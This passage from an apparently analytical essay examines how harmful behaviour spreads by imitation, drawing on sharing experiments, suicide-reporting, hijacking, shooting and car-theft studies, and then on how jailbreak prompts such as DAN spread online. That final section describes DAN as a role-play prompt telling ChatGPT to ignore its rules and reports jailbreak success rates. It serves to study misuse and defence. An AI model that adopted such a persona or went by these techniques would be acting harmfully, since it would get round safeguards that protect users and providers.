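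A company that releases a chatbot makes much the same decision. It can publish every exchange, as a reply bot does, let users choose which exchanges to share, or offer no way of sharing. The trial suggests that the first choice will spread a use of the chatbot much further than the second, even if each deliberate share is more convincing. Aral and Walker had no group with invitations alone, which would have matched a private chat with a share button. Notices produced about 21 times as many installations as invitations did per user who had the feature, so an invitation-only group might have done little better than the control group. But its members might have sent more invitations, because the app wouldn't already have been notifying their friends.

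The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The company feared that too many users without the sharing features would stunt the app's growth, so it limited the control group to 5% of users. Those 405 people had an average of 0.01 adopting friends each, or a handful of adoptions in total, so the standard error on the figure of 3.46 is large, at 1.18.

Users whose app sent notices also used it more. Aral and Walker tested several explanations and concluded that people probably used the app more because their friends had joined, and this extra use sent out more notices. A harasser might likewise carry on longer when the audience joins in.

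Copying should be easier on X than in the trial, because a friend who saw a notice still had to install the app, whereas anyone with an X account who reads a thread can already tag Grok. But embarrassment may deter misuse on X in a way the trial couldn't measure. Few people mind if their friends learn that they like a film, but people who want to make a degrading picture may avoid a tool that makes their request public.

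### Which example people copy

Seeing what others chose can also change which option people choose. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants rated each song they played and could then download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

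They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song gets the same share of downloads and 1 when one song gets them all. To measure unpredictability, they compared a song's share of downloads in each pair of worlds:

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

Here mᵢⱼ is song i's share of the downloads in world j. If quality alone decided success, a song would have about the same share in every world and uᵢ would be close to zero.

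Songs' popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds with visible counts than in the one without, and a song's popularity varied more between those eight worlds than chance differences in taste could explain. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The inequality and the variation between worlds were both greater in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them at random in a grid. Songs near the top of that list had both a high count and a prominent position, and the design can't separate the effects of the two. A social media feed that ranks posts by popularity combines them in the same way.

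A false popularity count can be self-fulfilling. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity shown for the songs, and most songs then gained or lost popularity to match the false ranking. A few accounts that praise a jailbreak, or bots that repost it, could perhaps make it popular in the same way, even if it was no better than its rivals.

A company could therefore test every known jailbreak against its own model, rank them by how well they work, and still fail to predict which one will catch on. Visibility might also help the company, by drawing most misusers to the same few techniques so that each fix stops more of them. People working alone in private chats may find many different techniques, which the company has to block one by one. We can't tell from the music market experiment whether this benefit would outweigh any growth in misuse, because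 Salganik and colleagues reported how downloads were shared among songs, not whether people who saw the counts downloaded more songs altogether.

### One example or several

Links that several friends had posted made up only 4.2% of the links in Facebook users' news feeds. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that most information on Facebook spreads by simple contagion, in which seeing one friend's post is enough to prompt someone to share it. They attributed this to how little effort it takes to share a link.

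Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, studied registering for a health forum, which takes slightly more effort. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites, gave each of them anonymous "health buddies", and emailed them whenever a buddy joined. Everyone within a network had the same number of buddies, either six or eight. In half of the networks, people's buddies were often buddies with each other, so someone could hear about the forum from several people in the same cluster. In the other half, Centola rewired the ties at random, which removed most of this overlap but shortened the paths across the network. He ran six matched pairs of networks for three weeks each.

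The forum reached 53.77% of people in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. If one contact were enough, it should have spread further in the random networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after the first. A third email raised their chances again, though by less, and further emails had no significant effect. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% of those who registered after two and 40% of those who registered after three.

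Centola randomised the shape of the network but not the number of emails each person got. Someone who received three emails had more active buddies and had already ignored the first two, so the figures for repeated emails are weaker evidence than the comparison between networks. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (2025) reports a country-scale marketing experiment that did randomise the number of sources, by encouraging either one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for mobile data. The two friends' signals strengthened each other, and two separate chances to persuade someone could not explain the result.

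If behaviour that others disapprove of needs this kind of reinforcement, closed groups could be more dangerous than their size suggests. Their members tend to see one another's posts, like people in Centola's clustered networks, so a closed group might persuade a larger share of its members than a public thread would of its readers. The figures on return visits suggest that those members might also be more likely to continue, while many people who copy a single public post might stop after one try. Nobody has tested either idea on AI misuse.

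### Copying bad behaviour

Joining a health forum is respectable, and people might react differently to an act that others disapprove of. According to the "broken windows" hypothesis, visible disorder encourages more disorder. In 2008 Kees Keizer and colleagues tested this in the Dutch city of Groningen by attaching flyers to parked bicycles. When graffiti covered the nearby wall despite a sign forbidding it, 69% of the cyclists littered, compared with 33% when the wall was clean. Seeing that others had broken one rule seemed to make the cyclists more willing to break a different one.

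Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, ran an experiment closer to a public AI thread. They paid 667 people to take a quiz and then comment on an article about why women should vote for Hillary Clinton. Half got an easy quiz, and half got one so hard that they answered an average of 1.9 of its 15 questions, which put them in a worse mood. Separately, half saw three ordinary comments already under the article, and half saw three abusive ones. Two experts judged whether each new comment was trolling, without knowing which group its writer was in. They counted insults and swearing as trolling, along with milder offences such as going off topic.

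| | Ordinary comments first | Troll comments first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% trolling | 47% trolling |
| Hard quiz | 49% trolling | 68% trolling |

Cheng and colleagues estimated that earlier troll comments raised the odds of trolling by 68% and the hard quiz raised them by 89%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the easy-quiz group, for example, troll comments raised the odds from 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 to 0.47/0.53 = 0.89. The researchers suggest that the article irritated many people, who hid their irritation until others' comments made it seem acceptable to show it.

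The study also examined 16.5 million comments on CNN's website to see whether this happens outside an experiment. About a quarter of the comments that readers flagged as abusive came from people with no earlier flagged comments. People who had merely taken part in a conversation where somebody else was flagged were more likely to have their next comment in a different discussion flagged (2.2% compared with 1.7%). The gap is small and, unlike the experiment, this comparison can't rule out other differences between the two groups as the cause.

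The experiment required everyone to write at least one comment, so it shows how others' example changes what people write once they have decided to take part. It provides little evidence on whether that example draws in people who would otherwise have stayed out. It also used only one political article and random usernames. Still, ordinary paid participants trolled at high rates, which makes it hard to believe that a fixed minority of bad people is responsible for all abuse.

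### Visible rules and removals

If seeing abuse encourages abuse, seeing a rule enforced might discourage it. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a test of this idea with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit community that then had 13.5 million subscribers. Matias published the full study in 2019. For 29 days, his software pinned a message to the top of randomly chosen discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the message listed the kinds of comment that moderators would remove, such as jokes and abuse, and mentioned that there were 1,200 moderators. The moderators altered their pages so they couldn't tell which discussions had the message.

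The trial covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, and the message raised this by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by an average of 70%, so strict rules didn't seem to deter them from commenting.

Together, those two results mean that moderators may have had more rule-breaking comments to deal with. Suppose a set of discussions would attract 100 newcomer comments without the message, of which about 48 would break the rules. With the message, it would attract 170, of which about 66 would break them. A larger share of comments would be acceptable, but the number of violations would rise by more than a third. An earlier analysis by Matias (2016) found a similar pattern in ordinary discussions, where total removals rose by 36.1%. In question-and-answer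 sessions with scientists, however, the message reduced the number of newcomer comments by 65.5% and total removals by 28.6%.

Matias could observe only people who commented, so he couldn't tell whether the message made individuals behave better or attracted better-behaved newcomers. Either effect would help a provider that wants less abuse on its platform, but only the first would mean that potential abusers had changed their minds.

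Messages about good behaviour don't always work. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of seven types of message as they entered a simulated social media feed. These included reminders of what others do, what others approve of and how behaviour affects users' reputations. None significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts. Matias's message may have worked better because it appeared where people were about to comment and warned that moderators would remove bad comments, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

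Evidence on seeing an actual punishment is weaker. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) studied people who saw a moderator's public explanation for removing someone else's post. It was a quasi-experiment, because the researchers didn't decide who saw the explanations. They compared about 9,700 users of r/AskReddit and r/science who had commented in a discussion that contained an explanation in June 2022 with users who had similar histories but hadn't commented in one. Over the next six months, the bystanders posted and replied to others more than the comparison group did, but moderators removed their posts at about the same rate (the effect on the removal rate was 0.000 in one community and 0.001 in the other).

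These bystanders therefore became more active without becoming noticeably more compliant. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that they may have learned to avoid one offence while still committing others, which an overall removal rate would miss. They also warn that explanations may teach people how to get round moderation. An AI system that explains its refusals in public could likewise teach people how to get round them, especially if it specifies which part of the request was unacceptable.

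Some other evidence suggests that people learn from seeing others punished. Jhaver and colleagues cite a 2017 study of the streaming site Twitch, in which Seering and colleagues found that banning a type of behaviour made it less frequent in other people's later messages. Matias's trial shows fairly convincingly that visible rules can raise compliance in one community. Visible removals may also raise compliance, but that evidence is mixed and none of it comes from a randomised trial.

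### What carries over to AI misuse

The finding most likely to carry over to AI misuse is that making an activity visible by default leads more people to take it up. This held for both links and a film app. It happens because people can't copy what they don't know about and rarely bother to tell others, which is also true of misuse. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The sevenfold effect on Facebook is close to the eightfold gap in imitation coefficients assumed in the earlier worked example, but this is a coincidence. The Facebook figure compares a person who sees a link with one who doesn't, whereas the imitation coefficient also depends on how many people see each example.

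A bigger problem is that almost none of the participants wanted to hurt anyone. Someone who has already decided to humiliate an ex-partner doesn't need to see that others approve. A public example might still teach them a technique, but posted rules will probably do little to stop them, because a harasser with a throwaway account has much less to lose than a newcomer to r/science who wants their comment to stay up. The experiments are more relevant to casual misusers, who join in because a thread makes misuse look funny or normal. They resemble the people in Cheng and colleagues' study, and both the example of others and posted rules could plausibly affect them.

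How much this matters depends on the mix of determined and casual misusers, which nobody has measured. If determined people cause most of the harm, hiding their requests will mainly slow the spread of techniques, but visibility could change how many people misuse the system if much of the harm comes from casual misusers.

A direct experiment would be difficult to run ethically, because it would mean showing abusive pictures of real people to a random half of a company's users to see who copies them. A company could instead show the system's refusals to a random half of users, hide them from the rest, and compare how many abusive requests each group then makes in public and in the private app. The group that sees refusals should make fewer abusive requests if refusals deter people, and more if they mostly give people the idea.

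## Copycat studies of suicide reporting, hijackings, shootings and car theft

Researchers can't run randomised trials to test whether publicity leads people to copy acts as harmful as hijackings, so they wait for a publicised case and check whether more people than usual do the same thing afterwards. A *copycat effect* is a rise caused by people seeing or hearing of earlier instances. This evidence is weaker than that from randomised trials on sharing links or joining a film app, but it concerns people who did serious harm, as the worst misusers of AI do.

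### Inferring imitation from timing

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

excess = acts observed after the publicity − acts expected without it

The observed number usually comes from official records. The expected number is an estimate of how many cases there would have been without the publicity, and a study's result can depend heavily on how researchers make that estimate. In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974), the sociologist David Phillips compared suicide statistics with the dates of newspaper stories about suicides. He calculated the expected number for a month by averaging the figures for the same month in the year before and the year after.

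Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) estimated the excess suicides in August 2014, the month a famous American entertainer died by suicide. The United States had 3,580 suicides in August 2013 and 3,912 in August 2015. Phillips's method averages the two, giving an expected figure of 3,746. Fink and colleagues instead fitted a model to the trend and seasonal pattern since 1999, which predicted 3,586. There were actually 4,003 suicides, 257 more than expected by Phillips's method and 417 more than expected by theirs.

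Even with a good estimate of the expected number, other explanations remain possible. One is a common cause, like the advertising that made doctors seem to copy each other in prescribing tetracycline. A recession, for example, could raise the number of suicides and also make editors more interested in them.

Chance can also make events look like copycats, because random events cluster more than most people expect. One dataset lists 232 mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013, or about one every 12.6 days. If they happened independently and at a constant rate, the chance of another one within t days would be 1 − e^(−t/12.6), which is 21% for three days and 67% for two weeks. Journalists would probably describe many of the killings that came within three days of the previous one as copycats.

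Publicity can also change what people record. A coroner who has just read about a suicide may be quicker to classify an ambiguous death as one. When Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) compared suicide trends in several Asian countries, they guarded against such errors by including deaths of undetermined intent, many of which were probably misclassified suicides. The problem would be worse for AI misuse, because after a scandal reporters and researchers search threads that nobody was monitoring before.

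### Suicide reporting

Phillips found that suicides in Britain and the United States rose after newspapers publicised a suicide. The rise was larger when the story got more publicity, and it occurred mainly where the story had appeared. That geographic pattern makes a national cause, such as a recession, an unlikely explanation. Phillips named the rise the Werther effect, after a novel by Goethe that people blamed for a series of suicides in the 1770s.

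More than 150 studies have since looked for the effect. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) included 31 that met its criteria and based its main estimates on the 20 with a moderate risk of bias. In the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide, total suicides were 13% higher than expected (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method were 30% higher (18% to 44%). For suicide coverage in general, each additional article was associated with a rise in suicides of only 0.2%, which could easily be due to chance.

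The figure for general coverage doesn't rule out harm from ordinary stories. It measures the effect of one more article, typically on the following day, whereas the celebrity figures compare periods of several weeks with and without a major story. The general figure also combines detailed accounts of deaths with stories about people who recovered from a crisis, which may prevent suicides.

The celebrity estimate has problems too. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, partly because entertainers' deaths had a larger effect (17%) than those of other celebrities (8%). Studies that found little or no effect also seemed to be missing from the published literature, which would make the average too high. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added the studies with a serious risk of bias, the estimate fell to 10%. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain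 and depends on who died.

Fink and colleagues counted 18,690 suicides in the United States from August to December 2014, compared with an expected 16,849. Deaths by the method in the news were 32% above expectations, and deaths by all other methods were 3% above. The total stayed near the top of the predicted range throughout 2015, although it should have dipped if the coverage had only hastened deaths that would have happened soon anyway. The deaths may therefore have been additional, or something else may have been pushing suicides up, in which case the coverage did not cause all 1,841 of the extra deaths.

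### More deaths or different methods

When deaths by a publicised method rise, some of the people who used it might otherwise have died by another method, which researchers call method substitution. If publicity only moved people from one method to another, total suicides would stay the same. In the celebrity studies, total suicides rose by 13%, and in 2014 deaths by other methods rose slightly instead of falling. Publicity about celebrity suicides therefore seems to lead to additional deaths.

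It is harder to tell what happens when a new method becomes known, because people take it up over several years while much else changes. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) examined three periods in which a rare method became common. The table shows how annual deaths per 100,000 people aged 15 and over changed between the start and end of each period.

| Group and period | New method | All other methods | Total |
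|---|---|---|---|
| Men, England and Wales, 1919–35 | +7.4 | −0.9 | +6.5 |
| Women, England and Wales, 1919–35 | +3.6 | +0.5 | +4.1 |
| Men, England and Wales, 1975–92 | +3.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| Women, England and Wales, 1975–92 | +0.4 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| Men, Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +10.9 | +3.1 | +14.0 |
| Women, Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +3.7 | +1.3 | +5.0 |

Total suicides rose in five of the six rows. Among men in England and Wales, a fall in other methods offset about an eighth of the new method's rise in the earlier period and a quarter in the later one. In Taiwan, no fall in other methods offset the rise, but total suicides had been increasing since 1992, well before the new method began to spread quickly. If they had never heard of the new method, some of the people who used it might have died by another.

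Chang and colleagues also found mixed results when a new suicide method spread through five Asian countries. Overall suicide rates rose as it spread in Hong Kong and Taiwan, while Japanese men seem largely to have switched to it from other methods.

A 2021 systematic review covered 29 restrictions that made a suicide method harder to use. Deaths by the restricted method typically fell by 1.18 per 100,000 people, while deaths by other methods barely changed (a median fall of 0.09). Larger falls in deaths by the restricted method were not associated with larger rises in deaths by other methods. Substitution of other methods happens in some places, but it usually seems far from complete.

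The same may not be true of AI misuse. A suicidal crisis often passes before the person finds another method, while someone with a grudge against an ex-partner can spend weeks looking for another image generator. A company that blocks one technique therefore needs to count abusive outputs from every technique to tell whether it reduced abuse or only changed how people produce it.

### The Vienna guidelines

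In the 1980s, suicides on Vienna's subway were increasing, and Austrian newspapers ran dramatic stories about them. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines for journalists in mid-1987 and campaigned for newspapers to follow them. Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting*, report that coverage changed markedly. Suicides and attempts on the subway fell by more than 80% from the first half of 1987 to the second and stayed fairly low afterwards.

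This is stronger evidence than a correlation between stories and deaths, because somebody deliberately changed the coverage. But the study compares a single city before and after the change. The association acted when the numbers were unusually high, so they might have fallen anyway. A temporary peak doesn't easily explain why they stayed low for years, though.

Evidence from other places is less encouraging. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, media reports were 33% more likely to leave out the suicide method. Only three studies measured suicides, and their combined result was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The biggest fall was in Austria, especially in regions where the guidelines' creators worked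 closely with journalists. So guidelines can change what newspapers print, but studies have not yet proven that they generally save lives.

The World Health Organization's current guidelines also recommend reporting that may help people. They encourage stories about people who coped with a crisis, and their first recommendation is to say where people can get help. In the United States and Canada, for example, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988, and in the UK and Ireland they can call Samaritans on 116 123.

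### Hijackings

Hijackings surged around the world in the late 1960s. The economist William Landes (1978) counted 19 successful or attempted hijackings outside the United States between 1961 and 1967, 174 in the next five years and 56 in the four years after that.

Robert Holden's *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986) tested whether hijackers in the United States were copying one another. Holden separated successful hijackings from failed ones, and hijackings for transportation from those for ransom. Successful hijackings were followed by more attempts of the same type, while failed ones had no detectable effect.

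That difference makes some common causes less plausible. If political unrest explained the clusters, for example, attempts should also have clustered around failed hijackings. But lax security could still produce Holden's pattern without imitation, because it would let more hijackers succeed and encourage others who noticed the lax security themselves.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) tested the copycat idea again on hijackings around the world, accounting for security measures. They estimated the hazard of a new attempt, which is the chance of one at a given moment if none has occurred since the last. The hazard rose after a run of hijackings close together, but only if they had succeeded. It fell when airports introduced metal detectors and put police at checkpoints.

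Landes attributed the decline in hijackings in the United States to the growing chance that a hijacker would be caught and imprisoned, without invoking imitation. That explanation is compatible with imitation, because a would-be hijacker who weighs the risks will pay attention to how the last attempt went, and a success suggests that the risk is low.

### Mass shootings

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, used a *self-exciting* model, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further ones. In simplified form:

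λ(t) = μ + sum over earlier incidents i of (n/τ) · e^(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

Here λ(t) is the expected number of incidents per day at time t, μ is the background rate, and tᵢ is the date of an earlier incident. n is how many new incidents each incident directly incites, and τ is how long the raised risk lasts on average. For mass killings with firearms (at least four deaths), Towers and colleagues estimated that τ was 13 days and n was at least 0.30.

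New incidents can incite others, so each killing eventually leads to an average of 0.30 + 0.30² + 0.30³ + …, or about 0.43 more. Each chain dies out because each killing directly incites fewer than one more on average (n < 1). In the Bass model, by contrast, people keep imitating earlier adopters until no potential adopters are left.

Towers and colleagues found contagion in school shootings as well, but not in shootings that killed fewer people. They suggest that those shootings are too common to get much national coverage. The difference would make sense if publicity causes the contagion, but they did not measure publicity directly.

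Other researchers doubt that there is any contagion. Lankford and Tomek (2017) found that the clusters of mass killings were consistent with chance. Towers and others replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* (2018) that the contagion model and chance predict almost the same share of killings within 14 days of the previous one, so a test that groups killings into 14-day windows can miss contagion. When they used the exact number of days between killings, they found more killings in the first few days after the previous one than chance predicted. The contagion model also fitted the data better, scoring 260.8 against 272.3 for chance on a standard measure where lower is better.

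A better fit shows that the killings were clustered, but not that publicity was the reason. *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (Fox et al., 2021) modelled shootings and news coverage together and found that shootings led to more coverage, but coverage had little effect on the number of shootings in the short term. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from the data. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2021) points out that "mass shooting" has no rigorous definition. The case for contagion is weaker for mass shootings than for celebrity suicides, because there are far fewer events and the studies conflict.

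### Car thefts after online videos

The closest parallel to AI misuse is a wave of car thefts in the United States. Many Kia and Hyundai models from 2011 to 2021 lacked an anti-theft device that was standard on most other cars. Teenagers in Milwaukee worked out a cheap way to steal them and filmed themselves doing it. The videos went viral in June 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that thieves in Philadelphia took 389 of these cars in 2019 and nearly 2,600 in 2022.

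Car theft was rising anyway, and thefts of most other popular models in Philadelphia doubled over the same period. To separate the videos' effect from the general rise, *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) compared the vulnerable cars with all other cars in 60 cities, using the same difference-in-differences method as the study of hidden likes on X. Thefts of the two groups had moved in parallel before June 2022. In the 15 months after the videos went viral, thefts of the vulnerable cars rose to 7.55 times their earlier level relative to other cars, from about 10 a month in each city to 75, or about 64,000 extra thefts in total.

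Rollins left out Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles because thefts of the vulnerable cars had already surged there before the videos became popular. Thieves in those cities had presumably learned the technique from people they knew or worked it out themselves. The technique could spread without a large audience, but it reached most other cities only after the videos became popular.

Rollins also used Facebook friendships to measure each city's social ties to Milwaukee. Thefts of the vulnerable cars rose about 55% more in the well-connected cities than in the others. The gap was widest in the first six months and then shrank, as we would expect if the videos reached well-connected cities first and the rest later. Online searches for the videos also rose sharply about a month before searches about the thefts did, so interest in the videos wasn't just a reaction to the crimes.

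The videos seem to have added crimes instead of shifting thieves from one target to another. Thefts of other cars also rose in the well-connected cities, by about one for every five extra thefts of the vulnerable models, perhaps because the police were overstretched. Violent crime, drug crime and burglary didn't change significantly. Compared with the other cities, arrests for car theft in well-connected cities rose by 27% among under-18s and 33% among people aged 18 to 25, but didn't clearly rise among people aged 31 to 35.

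Rollins thinks many of the young thieves wanted attention online. The same videos taught people how to steal the cars and made stealing them look exciting, so the data can't show how much of the rise came from wanting attention and how much from learning the technique. News coverage also grew along with the thefts and may have taught some thieves. This is still the best evidence in any of these fields that publicising an easy technique can cause a large rise in its use, because the comparison with other cars rules out most causes that affect car theft in general.

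The manufacturers began offering a software fix in February 2023. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) reports that the fix cut theft rates by more than half in upgraded cars. But by December 2023, only 30% of the eligible Hyundais and 28% of the eligible Kias in an insurance database had it, according to ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*. Halving thefts among 30% of the cars would reduce the total by only about 15%. Theft claims for the two makes rose slightly during 2023, from 11.5 per 1,000 insured vehicle years in the first half to 11.7 in the second, according to Carrier Management (2024).

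An AI company can fix a hosted model faster than this because it can change the model for every user at once. It can't do so for a model that people have downloaded to their own computers, so those are more like the cars.

### Success, detail and restraint

The hijacking studies suggest that people copy what they have seen succeed. The car videos fit this, since they showed successful thefts, but nobody compared them with videos of failures. Would-be thieves also kept trying to steal upgraded cars. Vandalism claims were 61% more common for these cars than for those without the upgrade, presumably because of failed thefts. Few of those failures would have gone viral, so other thieves may not have known that the technique had stopped working on some cars.

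Hill, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of suicidal behavior with exposure to suicide and suicide attempt*, found that people exposed to someone else's suicide attempt were more likely to attempt suicide themselves. This may not be imitation, since friends and relatives often share the same troubles, but because of this finding we can't assume that only completed acts spread.

For AI, the hijacking results suggest that a public thread in which the chatbot complies is much more dangerous than one in which it refuses. They don't show that visible refusals would deter anyone, because failed hijackings had no detectable effect on later attempts.

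There is stronger evidence that details of a technique affect which act people copy. Deaths by a publicised suicide method rise more than suicides overall, and hijackers copied the type of hijacking that had worked. *Media effects on suicide methods* (Cheng, Chen and Yip, 2017) found that in Hong Kong, each article about a new method was followed by 0.56 additional deaths by that method, and each article about other methods by 0.50 additional deaths by those methods. Articles about one group were followed by few additional deaths in the other. This match between the methods reported and the methods used is more convincing than the size of the estimates. At 0.56 deaths per article, news reports would have caused about 59% of all deaths by the new method, which seems too high even after the study's adjustments for divorce, unemployment and property prices.

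If AI misuse follows the same pattern, a viral thread should mostly increase similar requests to the same chatbot. The company could then predict which requests to block first. Fewer people might also learn how to repeat a request if news reports described the harm without quoting the request, although the description may be enough for people to repeat a plain request.

How well restraint works seems to depend partly on how widely people already know the technique. In Taiwan, Chen and colleagues (2013) found that each news item about the new suicide method was associated with a 16% rise in deaths by that method the next day. Newspapers reported less on it after early 2002, but the deaths stayed high, possibly because the method was by then known well enough to spread without publicity. Fortune (2023) reported that Hyundai worked with TikTok and other platforms to remove the theft videos,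 but new ones kept appearing and more thefts followed.

Vienna did better even though its newspapers had covered the subway deaths for years, so late restraint can sometimes help. But the Austrian campaigners had to persuade only a limited number of newspapers, while TikTok had to deal with anyone who had a phone. Once users have taken screenshots, a company that deletes abusive chatbot threads is closer to TikTok's position. Deleting the first few threads might keep a technique obscure, but after a week of headlines the company would have to change what the chatbot agrees to do.

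## How jailbreak prompts have spread online

People mostly use jailbreaks in private chats, but they often find them on public forums, chat servers and websites that collect prompts. A forum post can give readers more than a video of a car theft does, because it contains the jailbreak itself, which they only have to paste into a chatbot.

Researchers can count the posts that share jailbreak prompts and see which accounts made them, but normally only the chatbot's provider can see who used the prompts afterwards. There is therefore much better evidence on how people share jailbreaks than on how many people use them.

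### DAN

The best-known early jailbreak is DAN, short for "do anything now", which asked ChatGPT to play a character that ignored OpenAI's rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced the earliest copy in their data to a post on 8 January 2023 in r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, a Reddit community for sharing prompts. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than six weeks earlier, on 30 November 2022. About a month after the post, altered versions appeared in other Reddit communities and on Discord, where people join chat servers through invitation links.

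DAN may be older than that. The data include fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022. The prompts from r/ChatGPT, the largest Reddit community for ChatGPT users, begin only in February 2023, so the researchers would have missed any DAN prompt posted there in December.

New versions of the original DAN stopped appearing in October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT against them. By then people were also sharing more elaborate prompts, some twice as long. The average length of new jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, months in which OpenAI also released updated models. Longer jailbreaks weren't clearly more successful, but pasting 900 words takes hardly more effort than pasting 400.

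### Who posts jailbreaks

Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three prompt websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own tags.

Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 shared jailbreaks, and 78.7% of those did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine jailbreaks each. The most prolific was a Discord account that refined and posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted jailbreaks written for GPT-3.5 to newer models.

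If each one-time sharer posted a single prompt, they supplied about 45% of the jailbreaks, and the 28 persistent accounts supplied about 18%. The persistent accounts each posted far more on average than the rest, but banning all of them would still have left most of the collection online. Posting was also much more concentrated in some communities than in others. On r/ChatGPTJailbreak, 183 accounts posted 225 jailbreaks, while on one Discord server three accounts posted 61.

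We can't tell from these figures who invented the jailbreaks. Someone who posts once may be passing on a friend's prompt, and someone who posts for months may be collecting other people's. Shen and colleagues think most sharers were amateurs. They also found that comments under the posts often discussed whether the prompt worked, so readers did some of the testing for each other. This should help a stranger's prompt spread if people otherwise wait for confirmation before trying it.

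The prompts' wording is better evidence of copying. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn each prompt into each of the others, linked those that were similar enough, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared prompts from each of these small families, in two places, over 42 days. For the larger families, the averages were 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. Most jailbreaks therefore hardly spread, like most posts in the Twitter data, while people copied and altered a few texts for months.

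The 183 accounts that posted jailbreaks on r/ChatGPTJailbreak made up about 1.4% of its 13,500 members at the time. Some of the other members were presumably just curious, but the data doesn't include anyone who used a jailbreak without posting about it.

### Popular jailbreaks and effective ones

A jailbreak might spread because it works well, or because people see it is already popular. To test how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues combined five from each of the 11 largest families with 390 questions in categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

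GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, partly because some were about topics it seldom refused to discuss, such as political lobbying and legal advice. With a jailbreak, it answered an average of 68.5%. For questions about illegal activity, the share it answered rose from 5% to 52%.

The researchers then tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families, which succeeded 64.4% of the time. Prompts that worked more than 95% of the time made up 27% of prompts in the large families and 12% in the small ones. So effective prompts seem to have had a better chance of spreading, but many that were just as effective stayed obscure. This resembles the music market experiment, in which the best songs rarely did badly but success otherwise depended heavily on luck. A company that tests only the most popular jailbreaks would miss some of the most effective.

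### From forums to prompt websites

Until August 2023, between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks in the data each month came from Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% came from prompt websites. Shen and colleagues say that people had begun to offer jailbreaks packaged with a model as a service on these sites, while more of the advertising happened on the forums. Visitors to such a site don't need to paste in the jailbreak themselves.

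The size of this shift is uncertain because two of the three websites had no jailbreaks in the data after June 2023. The later figures therefore depend on the third, FlowGPT, where users chose the "jailbreak" tag themselves. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) later searched a larger version of the same collection for jailbreaks that would work with any harmful request. They discarded 1,036 prompts, all from FlowGPT. Most were long role-playing scenarios for getting explicit stories out of weakly protected models, so some of the apparent move from forums to websites may have been a growing interest in erotic role-play.

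Before the shift, a jailbreak usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Those that started on Discord took longer to spread. One family took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest that the delay was deliberate, because users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly in case someone detected them.

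Those users evidently expected a jailbreak to stop working sooner if it was publicized. If they were right, secrecy both helps and harms the public, because fewer people learn the technique but it works for longer for those who do. The worked example of the Bass model had the same trade-off.

### OpenAI's November 2023 update

OpenAI doesn't seem to have made much early use of the fact that jailbreaks were public. Shen and colleagues ran their tests on three versions of GPT-3.5, with these success rates:

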